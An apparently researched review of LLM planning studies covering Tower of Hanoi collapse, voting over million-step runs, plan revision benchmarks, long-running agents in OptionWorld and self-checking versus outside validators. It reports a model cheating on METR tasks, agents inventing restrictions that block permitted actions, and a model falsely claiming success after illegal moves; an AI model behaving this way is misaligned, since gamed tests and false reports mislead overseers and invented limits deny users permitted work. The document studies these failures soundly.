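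In a small-scale example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then made an illegal one by putting disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves, and its answer ended with the statement that all the disks had reached the last peg.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised three objections:

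- A complete list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so the largest puzzles did not fit within the models' output limits. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. The study had counted these impossible cases as failures.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models did very well on 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, though he ran only a few trials.

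The second objection was right. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Output limits explain less of the failure. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early. But stopping early would leave a short list of legal moves, whereas in Shojaee and colleagues' data on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

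The simple formula explains a good deal of the collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate it roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, so the formula predicts about 3% with nine, where its performance did collapse. A sudden drop in success as disks are added can therefore come from a steady error rate of less than 1% per move. The formula does not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

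Lawsen's program test shows that the models could produce the method, perhaps from memory, since the puzzle is so famous. A computer would make the moves, so the test does not show that the models could carry out the method themselves. The models mostly failed at execution, which also fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that the algorithm did not help.

### A million moves without an error

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model does better at the Tower of Hanoi when it is told where the disks are. The model made one move at a time in a simulated puzzle, which returned the resulting state after each move. Its performance collapsed no later with this correct external record than without it.

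A month later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received the current state, the previous move and this rule: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. With two disks, the calls would go like this:

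| Call | State received | Move chosen | State returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disks 1 and 2 on the left peg | Disk 1 to the middle | 2 left, 1 middle |
| 2 | 2 left, 1 middle | Disk 2 to the right | 1 middle, 2 right |
| 3 | 1 middle, 2 right | Disk 1 to the right | Disks 1 and 2 on the right peg |

For every move, the program asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with a lead of $k$ votes with probability

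$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, roughly the model's accuracy when its answers were short, and a required lead of $k = 3$, voting cuts the chance of a wrong decision from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

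In practice, errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top. To reduce such repeated errors, the program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong much more often.

In this system, the model worked out each new state itself, and the program only stored it and passed it on. The voting covered both the move and the new state. The program checked only the format and whether each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once.

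The error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Passing in the state seems to have kept it from rising, probably because each call had a short, fresh context. But even at a steady rate of one error per thousand moves, half of all runs would contain a mistake within about 700 moves. The researchers also needed voting to reach a million moves.

The result is also weak evidence about planning, because the researchers gave the model the method. The rule allows exactly one move at each step, so the model never has to choose between alternatives or look ahead. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately tested only execution.

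### When every vote is wrong

Voting works only if the correct answer is the model's most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time at a step and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct decision to about 23%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, in which two rows of pieces have to change places. They again gave the models the strategy. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves their error rates were above 50% in the larger puzzles. Using a separate call for each move, with voting, did not reliably get past these moves. After an error, the next call received the wrong state and had no history that might reveal the mistake.

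When the votes disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the program counted votes across these longer sequences. This gave the model more context, and a mistake could show up as a contradiction a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. One-move calls failed beyond 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves.

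GPT-5.2 was more accurate on later moves when its first move in a sequence was correct. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that correct steps in the context can prevent errors, while wrong ones can encourage them. A system that passes on only the current state loses both effects.

### How long a task agents can complete

Agents now do work that takes people many hours, even though it involves a very large number of steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of nearly five hours in late 2025, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

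By June 2026, METR could no longer give a reliable figure for the newest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the two higher figures are far beyond what the test can measure. Earlier figures also rested on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place.

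METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes these agents as running inside a program that lets them call tools, so they are not standalone models. They can keep notes and partial results in files, run code and see the error messages. An agent can find a faulty line of code by running it and then fix it, so a single error need not ruin the task, whereas in LeCun's formula it does. METR's figures do not show how much of the agents' success comes from the files, the feedback or the model's own ability to correct itself.

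## Revising a plan after conditions change

A correct plan can still fail if a flight is late or a road closes partway through. The planner then has to revise the plan after some of its actions have already happened.

If conditions change after action $a_k$ in a plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, a valid revision keeps $a_1, \ldots, a_k$ and replaces only later actions. The new actions must start from the actual state at that moment and work under a changed transition function $\gamma'$, in which, for example, a drive takes longer. The goal and constraints usually stay the same.

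A wedding problem from *REALM-Bench* shows what information a planner needs to revise a plan. Alex and Jamie land at Boston airport at 11:00 and 12:30 and need a lift to the venue. Pat reaches the venue by car at 12:00, and Chris, who also has a car, is free there from 13:30. Someone has to collect a gift from a shop and clothes from a tailor who closes at 14:00. Everyone must be at the venue for photographs at 15:00. At 13:00, an accident near the airport triples all travel times to and from the airport.

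Suppose Pat drove to the airport at noon, picked up both guests and set off for the venue at 12:50. To revise the plan at 13:00, a planner needs five pieces of information:

| What the planner needs | In this case |
|---|---|
| The fixed past | Pat has already been to the airport and left it with both guests |
| The present state | Pat's car is ten minutes into its drive; nobody has collected the clothes or the gift |
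| The commitments still in force | The lifts for Alex and Jamie, and the photographs at 15:00 |
| The new fact | Drives to and from the airport now take three times as long |
| The affected part of the plan | Pat's current drive and anything that depends on it |

Chris's drives between the venue, the tailor and the shop don't go through the airport, so the accident doesn't affect them. This allows a local repair in which Pat continues to the venue and Chris runs both errands.

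### The wedding test

Chang and Geng gave this problem to four models in March 2025: Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They used the problem as a case study for SagaLLM, their system for storing people's locations, schedules and constraints outside the model.

Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but did not update the drive under way. In its revised schedule, Pat's car reaches the tailor and the clothes are collected by 13:25, as if there were no delay. DeepSeek R1 placed Pat at the venue at 13:00 and sent the car to the airport, although Pat had already reached the airport at 12:40 under the original schedule. It also doubled the normal 40-minute drive to 80 minutes instead of tripling it. In its schedule, the guests arrive at 15:55, almost an hour late for the photographs. Chang and Geng report that GPT-4o made errors similar to DeepSeek's.

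They give a formula for a journey that is partly complete when a delay begins. If $T_{\text{total}}$ is the normal duration, $T_{\text{elapsed}}$ the time already driven and $M$ the factor by which traffic slows, then

$$T_{\text{affected}} = \max(0,\; T_{\text{total}} - T_{\text{elapsed}}), \qquad T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{elapsed}} + M \cdot T_{\text{affected}}.$$

Pat is 10 minutes into the 40-minute drive from the airport to the venue. The remaining 30 minutes become 90, so the whole drive takes 100 minutes and the car arrives at 14:30.

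o1's published schedule makes exactly this calculation, without an outside record. It also gives both errands to Chris, who collects the clothes by 13:50 and is back at the venue with everything at 14:40. Every constraint holds. *REALM-Bench* says of this problem that language models are "inherently stateless" and so cannot keep track of earlier events in the schedule. o1's answer is a counterexample.

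Chang and Geng call o1's solution feasible but coarse, because o1 did not work out whether Pat had already passed the accident. If Pat had, the car would arrive early and the plan would still work. Yet they state that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, which seems to conflict with their description of o1's plan as feasible.

The present state matters a great deal here. In Claude 3.7's original schedule, Pat drives from the airport to the gift shop, while in its revised schedule the car has been heading for the tailor. The same formula gives very different results for the three possible destinations:

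| Heading for | Normal drive | Minutes left at 13:00 | After tripling | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 40 minutes | 30 | 90 | 14:30, in time for the photographs |
| Tailor | 30 minutes | 20 | 60 | 14:00, just as the tailor closes |
| Gift shop | 45 minutes | 35 | 105 | 14:45, with another 25 minutes to the venue |

Driving on to the gift shop would mean missing the photographs. A planner that has the wrong destination can therefore revise a plan badly even if all its arithmetic is right.

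DeepSeek's error is the clearest case of lost state in the study. An outside record with the entry "Pat: reached airport 12:40" might well have prevented it. But Chang and Geng don't print a SagaLLM schedule for this problem or say how many times they ran each model. Their final comparison rates SagaLLM with words such as "Always" and "Guaranteed" and gives no measured success rates.

### The delayed flight

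The second case study returns to the family dinner. At 13:00, James reports that his plane will land at 16:00 instead of 13:00. Luggage, car rental and the drive take him another two hours, so he gets home at exactly 18:00, and someone else has to fetch Emily.

A valid revision is fairly easy to find by hand. Michael reaches the house at 15:00 and drives to the airport, where Emily has been ready since 15:00. They leave at 16:00, reach Grandma's at 17:00 and arrive home with her at 17:30. Sarah stays with the oven throughout.

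Claude 3.7 sent Sarah to the airport instead, and its schedule broke four constraints:

| Requirement | Claude 3.7's revised schedule |
|---|---|
| Someone is at home while the oven is on | Sarah leaves at 14:45, and the house is empty for at least an hour |
| The drive to the airport takes 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The side dishes take two hours | 90 minutes |
| Dinner is at 18:00 | 18:30 |

Further attempts in the same conversation still broke some of the constraints, including the one about the oven. According to Chang and Geng, o1 again met them all but added half an hour to James's drive for possible traffic, which would make him late because his journey had no slack. The guess about traffic is reasonable, but the planner should probably have asked the family before changing the drive time they had supplied.

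In *MACI*, Chang (2025) reported an earlier trial of the same disruption. DeepSeek moved dinner to 19:00. GPT-4o met the deadline but sent Michael to the airport and Sarah to Grandma's at 15:00, leaving the oven unattended for an hour. Chang notes that both models had all the necessary information.

Chang and Geng attribute such failures to narrowed attention, in which a model focuses on the latest change and ignores earlier constraints. That may be right, but text length is unlikely to be the cause, because the whole problem takes up less than a page, far less than the texts in which researchers have found models missing information.

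It is also doubtful that a record of where everyone is would have prevented these errors, since the rule about the oven was already in the prompt. The models needed a checker to test the new schedule against every rule. SagaLLM has both a record and validation agents, so even a perfect result would not show which one a planner needs.

### Ten runs with ALAS

The first ALAS paper reports a more systematic version of the dinner test. Geng and Chang announced the delay at noon, while Michael was still driving from New York, and ran each system ten times. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek each failed seven times. Their failed plans put Emily in a taxi, which the rules forbid, fetched Grandma too late or not at all, or missed the 18:00 deadline. ALAS succeeded in all ten runs.

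Ten runs are enough to suggest a real difference on this problem, but too few to estimate its size precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 69% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and about 7% to 65% for three out of ten.

The paper includes one failed schedule but doesn't name the model that produced it. In it, Michael leaves home at 15:15, reaches the airport at 16:15, waits until 16:45 for Emily to collect her luggage, and drives her home by 17:45. The schedule then includes the statement that Grandma cannot come to dinner.

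That conclusion is wrong, apparently because of two separate mistakes. The first seems to be a failure to track Emily's state, since she landed at 14:30 and by 16:15 would have had her luggage for more than an hour. The second is the choice of route. If Michael had left at once and driven by way of Grandma's, all three would have been home at 17:45. Correcting only one mistake would get Grandma home at 18:15. A better record could supply Emily's state, but the planner would still have to find the route.

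In the plan printed in ALAS, Michael changes course at noon and drives straight to the airport. He picks up Emily at 15:00, takes her home and brings Grandma back by 17:00. This leaves an hour to spare, but only if Michael can reach the airport at the same time he would have reached the house, and the problem gives no driving time from New York to the airport.

Several features of the comparison make it hard to credit the result to persistent state:

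- ALAS also had a validator and a procedure for repairing its plans, and it took 12.1 seconds on average against 4.8 for the other models.
- A separate common-sense agent supplied realistic details, such as time for luggage and car rental.
- Geng and Chang tested only models that had "survived sequential planning", yet they left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had consistently produced valid schedules before the delay.
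- They designed both the system and the problem.

Leaving out Gemini is the most serious of these, because it was the strongest standalone model in the first part of the experiment. The test supports the claim that ALAS revised this dinner plan better than two models from early 2025, but it cannot show that standalone models in general need an outside record to revise it well.

### Ride-sharing

In a problem from the same paper, three cars have to take four passengers to the airport by deadlines between 8:45 and 9:00. All the systems met the deadlines. Over ten runs, ALAS's schedules averaged 95.1 km of driving, 20% less than the standalone models' 118.9 km.

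This figure concerns the initial plan, not a revision. No events had occurred yet, so a record of them could hardly explain it. ALAS's average also leaves room for improvement, since one car can pick up the passengers at A and B and drive to the airport in 43 km, and another can do the same from C and D in 44 km, for a total of 87 km.

At 8:05 the passenger at B cancels, and a new passenger at F asks to reach the airport by 9:30. Geng and Chang report that ALAS replanned successfully in every trial, while the standalone models lost track of cars, assigned passengers twice or ignored the new deadline. They don't give a failure rate for the standalone models.

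The test may require less memory than it seems to. In the 87 km schedule, no car has to leave before about 8:15, since the first trip takes half an hour. A planner that received the message at 8:05 could discard its old plan and start again with the corrected list of passengers. A cancellation at 8:30, with two people already in a car, would better test whether a planner can revise its plan without changing what has already happened.

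### Noticing the change and choosing how much to revise

Few outside groups have repeated these case studies. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes one attempt, which was part of a comparison between SagaLLM and a system from the software company WSO2. The researchers hit failures in SagaLLM's published code, wrote to its authors and received no reply, so they had to change the code themselves. They also had to write the tools for the *REALM-Bench* problems, because the benchmark supplies only descriptions. Their results are therefore for a modified version of SagaLLM.

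*PlanBench* (2022) comes from a different group, but its published results are for GPT-4 and an older model, so they are weak evidence about current models.

In Chang and Geng's tests, a message announces each disruption, but an agent at work may have to notice a disruption unaided. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested agents with tools that failed in several ways, including by returning corrupted values with no error message, although the corruption was obvious to an attentive reader. In one comparison of five open-weight models, GLM-5.1 did best, with an average success rate of 37%, or 42% when it received a hint. The other four averaged between 22% and 27% without the hint. An external record of the plan's state would not help an agent that copies a corrupted value into it.

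Once an agent knows about a change, it can repair part of the plan or replan from scratch. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares these approaches on trips in which bookings and other resources are disrupted. One system, which used a language model and the solver Z3 to replan the whole trip, had the highest success rate with a Gemini model when several disruptions occurred together. IPyHOPPER, which repairs a plan by revising the affected branches of a hierarchy of tasks, did about as well overall on single disruptions and preserved more of the original trip.

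This complicates Geng and Chang's argument for local repair. They warn that replanning everything can cause needless changes, and the travel results support them, since both repair methods made fewer edits. But when much of the plan is damaged, a small repair may not be enough. Replanning from scratch is sound as long as the planner receives what has already happened and the existing commitments as constraints.

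Sometimes neither repairing nor replanning is worthwhile. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models the value of a repair, $U_R(d)$, as falling with the size of the disruption, $d$. In this model, if replanning is worth less than abandoning the plan, the agent should repair only while $U_R(d)$ exceeds $W$, the value of abandoning it. In the wedding example, giving up on the gift would be sensible if collecting it meant missing the photographs.

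### Long-running tasks in OptionWorld

The best recent evidence comes from agents that manage a simulated person's affairs. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built eight such worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems to discover and resolve. For example, an insurer may report a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. New records arrive, permissions change and contacts become unavailable, so an agent must keep revising its plan.

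The researchers ran each of six systems three times in every world. Five of them started a new conversation each day but received their saved notes, the conditions they had chosen to monitor, and feedback on earlier actions. They could also look up records they had read before. The sixth, GPT-6 Astra, ran in a separate setup based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Problems resolved | Failures classed mainly as state or updating errors |
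|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 13.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 6.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.8% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of each system's classified failures. Reviewers gave every failure one label, and across all six systems the labels divided as follows:

| Main problem | Share of 1,936 failures |
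|---|---|
| Needed facts not found, not combined or not retained | 30.2% |
| Poor choice of action, or failure to adjust it | 21.3% |
| A restriction that the agent invented | 18.9% |
| State or updating error | 6.4% |
| Error in carrying out an action | 2.0% |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 21.3% |

The 6.4% figure is evidence against the idea that losing track of state is the main reason current agents fail, but external state might still prevent more than 6.4% of failures.

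The agents already had external state in the form of notes, so the figure measures what still goes wrong with notes available. It might be much higher without them, but *OptionWorld* includes no test of agents without notes.

The labels also split up what Chang and Geng would probably call loss of state. The label for missing facts covers both an agent that reads a fact and later forgets it and one that never found it. Missed changes can also fall under other labels. In one run involving a food business, Gemini noticed that the times for an inspection and a pickup overlapped, but the person it needed to ask was unavailable on day 10. That person was available by day 15, and the deadline was day 22, but Gemini never tried again. Zhang and colleagues discuss this under missed actions, although Gemini had also failed to register that the obstacle was gone.

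To better estimate how many failures memory alone could fix, the researchers saved the text each agent received before its decisions in five of the systems. In 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%), the key facts were still in the last input before the deadline, so storing them again would not have helped much. The other 64.5% include cases where the agent never found the facts as well as cases where it lost them, so that figure is at best a generous upper limit on the share of failures that better memory of those facts could prevent.

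The agents did well when feedback included exact instructions for revising. In 225 cases, a request came back for correction or only partly resolved, with instructions and enough time to act. The agents sent an acceptable follow-up every time, and 200 of these follow-ups led to the desired result. The agents had much more trouble recognising on their own when to try again.

Notes could also make matters worse. On day 19 of one run, an office rejected a rent-review request from Qwen. Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved an instruction to retry after a "companion entry" appeared, though no rule required one. On day 24, it read the note, saw that no entry had appeared and took no action.

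To test the effect of a false note directly, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact someone. They kept the facts, the tools and the real permissions the same. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts with the false note, and in all 60 with a corrected one. When the researchers reworded the false note without changing its meaning, the model made only 8 inquiries, so it was evidently responding to the note's content rather than its wording.

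## Self-checking and outside checkers

When Qwen followed its own mistaken note in *OptionWorld*, it relied on a claim that nothing outside the model had tested. Geng and Chang see a similar weakness in planning, where developers often ask the model that proposed a plan to approve it too, or run the check inside the same context. They call this circular verification. If a planner overlooks the rule about the oven when it writes a schedule, it may well overlook it again when it reviews the schedule.

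Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that a model that plans badly will check plans well just because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. They argue that if a model mostly recalls text that resembles the problem, the amount of computation the problem requires hardly matters. They tested this on GPT-4.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

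The researchers chose three types of task for which a short program can judge any answer:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network one of a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
- The planning tasks came from Blocksworld and from its disguised version with misleading words.

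GPT-4 answered each problem, then judged in a separate query whether its answer was correct and what was wrong with it. If it rejected the answer, the next prompt included all earlier answers and criticisms. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or after 15 rounds.

For comparison, the researchers used a sound checker for both the verdict and the feedback, with VAL checking the plans. They also tried leaving out the feedback and simply resending GPT-4 the original prompt until the sound checker passed an answer. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain.

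| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Up to 15 retries, no feedback | Up to 25 retries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-checking helped only in ordinary Blocksworld. Elsewhere GPT-4 would have done better to keep its first answer, because it rejected correct answers and then ran out of rounds on worse ones. The researchers measured its verdicts separately:

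| Task | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The low rate of wrong approvals in graph colouring is misleading because GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. Of the 30 colourings it approved, 25 were wrong. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, whereas rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

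GPT-4's criticisms were unreliable too. They cited connections that the network did not contain and made mistakes about whether preconditions held. In the Game of 24, the model sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked it wrong.

Retrying without feedback kept most of the gain from the sound checker, so Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters much less than earlier work had claimed. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, the loop reached 60% when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also reported the first error.

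Retrying also has limits. Given 15 attempts at each Blocksworld task, GPT-4 solved 68% of the tasks. If it had a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved 99.95% of them in 15 independent attempts, so some tasks must have been nearly impossible for GPT-4 and others easy.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, had already proposed a general design along these lines. They argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are good sources of ideas. In their design, the model proposes and other programs decide:

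1. The user describes the problem, and the model may help to fill gaps in the description.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. If a checker needs the plan in a special format, the model translates it.
4. A set of checkers, called critics, tests the plan. Hard critics test its correctness, including its timing and use of resources; VAL can be one of them. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and may be language models.
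5. If a hard critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop goes back to step 2. The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, every error or a suggested repair.
6. Once every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.

People help write the domain description and clarify the request, but they take no part in the loop. Someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the solution without realizing it. Questioners did this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to their body language.

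With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 scored 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in logistics, the figures Sel and colleagues used for comparison. It scored only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld because it seldom proposed a plausible plan. On TravelPlanner, critics for the budget and other rules raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score about sixfold within ten rounds, but from a starting score of 0.7%, so the great majority of requests still ended without an acceptable plan.

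The guarantee covers only the plans the system accepts. Each is valid according to the hard critics, however poor the model's other proposals were. The system may still fail to find a plan when a valid one exists, because the model may never propose it.

VAL can reject every plan proposed for an unsolvable task, but it cannot establish that no valid plan exists. The model has to identify the task as unsolvable, or a solver has to prove it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their four older models ten unsolvable tasks as well as the 40 solvable ones, and the models identified the unsolvable tasks in under 10% of attempts. In an earlier study they cite, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks.

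Newer results have made the claim that language models can't plan outdated, but the loop in which a model proposes plans and an outside checker tests them doesn't depend on that claim. Corrêa and colleagues used far stronger models and still relied on VAL, a plan validator, to check the plans.

### The appeal to Gödel

Chang and Geng offer a theoretical reason for outside checking. In the SagaLLM paper, they trace the weakness of self-validation to "intrinsic boundaries identified by Gödel's incompleteness theorems". In the first ALAS paper, they say the same principle inspired their separate validator.

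Kurt Gödel published the two theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. If a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program could list, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

None of this stops a program from checking a finite plan. The family dinner involves five people, a few dozen facts and nine rows of actions, and a checker only has to go through them. The systems that Gödel studied can prove every true statement that a finite calculation like this can confirm, but they cannot prove certain true claims about all whole numbers. In classical planning, there is even a procedure that always correctly answers the harder question of whether any valid plan exists, though it may be very slow.

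A language model is not a formal system of this kind, because its answers do not follow from axioms and it can contradict itself. If the theorems did prevent a planner from checking plans, a second language model could not check them either, because the theorems would also apply to it. A planning program can also include VAL as a component and use it to check its own plans.

The introduction to the later ALAS paper makes the charge of circularity without mentioning Gödel, and the argument loses nothing.

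### What an approval is worth

The stronger case for separate checking comes from measured error rates. Suppose a share $p$ of the proposed plans is valid, and a checker approves a share $a$ of the invalid plans and rejects a share $r$ of the valid ones. The share of approved plans that are valid is then

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}.$$

With GPT-4's Blocksworld figures ($p = 0.40$, $a = 0.186$, $r = 0.155$), 75% of approved plans would be correct and one in four would fail. A sound checker never approves a wrong plan ($a = 0$), so every plan it approves is correct, no matter how bad the planner is.

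The formula assumes that all invalid plans are equally easy to catch, which probably overstates how well self-checking works. If a model plans wrongly because it misread a rule, the same misreading will make the plan look right. Repeating the loop makes this worse, because the model rejects invalid plans until it produces one whose errors it can't detect.

### What makes a second call independent

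In ALAS, the validator gets a fresh, short prompt with extracts from the log instead of the planner's context. According to Chang and Geng, SagaLLM checks the family dinner plan with two such validators, one for travel and one for food, each with a context of less than 1,000 tokens.

Checking a plan in a fresh context removes the planner's arguments for it and the long text in which the model might overlook a rule. It also removes earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues found can cause new ones. This helps, but a second call to the same model uses the same weights and may misread the same rule. Stechly and colleagues sent their checking prompt as a separate query, and GPT-4 still rejected 96% of the correct colourings. A different model would probably share fewer of the planner's mistakes, though models trained on similar text are likely to share some.

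Geng and Chang tested ALAS without its validator, but did not compare a validator that has a fresh context with one that shares the planner's context. Their results therefore can't show whether the isolation itself helps. They also leave formal guarantees of the validator's soundness to future work.

A coded checker applies the same rule the same way every time, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. If a rule is wrong, a programmer can find it and correct it once. But the checker tests only the rules someone has written. In *SPIN* (2026), a system for planning industrial tasks, a coded validator checks that steps are numbered consecutively, depend only on earlier steps, and are assigned to permitted agents. A plan can pass all these checks and still fail to accomplish the task.

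*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system that combines the two kinds of check. Each step of a plan comes with Python tests, criteria for a language model to apply, or both. For the dinner, code could confirm that someone is at home whenever the oven is on, while a language model might flag that the schedule leaves no time to collect luggage.

In that system, however, the planner also writes the tests, because they are part of the plan. If it misreads a rule, it can write the same mistake into the code, which will then enforce it. A checker written in code is independent only if its rules come from somewhere other than the planner.

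### Whether newer models check better

The best evidence for self-checking comes from Google DeepMind. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its own plans up to ten times. They prompted the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

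| Tasks | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

In the first and last rows, the self-critique score uses a majority vote of five verdicts on each plan. With a single verdict, the scores were 85.5% and 35.2%.

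The gains depend heavily on the prompt. On a separate set of tasks with three to seven blocks, the full prompt raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. The score fell to 74.4% without the domain definition, to 64.0% without the three-part instruction as well, and to 57.5%, close to where it started, when the request to check every action was also dropped. Self-checking worked when the model checked each action in turn, as VAL does. This may partly explain why these results are so much better than GPT-4's, although the models also differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld.

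The gap between self-critique and the sound checker is small, but users know when the sound checker's loop has failed. Under self-critique they may not, because the most common error was approving an invalid plan, and such approvals accumulated from round to round.

These models all date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2025) tested a reasoning model, GPT-5, alongside GPT-4o, asking both to judge whether plans from the PlanBench benchmark were valid. GPT-4o judged 80.4% of the plans correctly and rejected roughly a third of the valid ones. GPT-5 judged 99.6% correctly, even at its low reasoning setting.

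The reported rates imply that GPT-5 approved only about 0.5% of the invalid plans. If 40% of the proposals were valid, the formula above gives more than 99% valid plans among those it approved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are inherently unable to validate plans. But PlanBench's tasks are small, and the test does not measure how well GPT-5 catches its own mistakes, because it had not written these plans.

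Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for NuSMV, a program that tests whether such a description has a stated property. With GPT-5's translations, NuSMV gave no verdict in 6.9% of cases and was correct in 95.9% of the rest. This was worse than GPT-5's direct judgement, because NuSMV could only test the description that GPT-5 had written. Some descriptions passed although they did not fully match the original plan.

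Evidence from longer, messier tasks is less encouraging. In the study of failed agent runs, even GPT-5.5 could not reliably find where an error began. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found no benefit from adding a critic to agents built on the older models they tested. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### What a checker has to know

Even a sound checker can approve a plan that will fail, because it tests the plan only against the state it receives. In the family dinner example, James was due to drive Emily home from the airport until his flight was delayed. If the checker's state doesn't include the delay, it will pass the original schedule, since every precondition and rule still holds in that state, and Emily will be left waiting at the airport.

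SagaLLM's travel validator keeps a record, outside the model, of each person's current state, the time of their next scheduled change and the constraints that apply to them. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a language model proposes an action and a program checks it against declared constraints and the current recorded state. If the action passes, the program adds it to a permanent log and updates the recorded state. The action can have an effect outside the system only after it has been logged.

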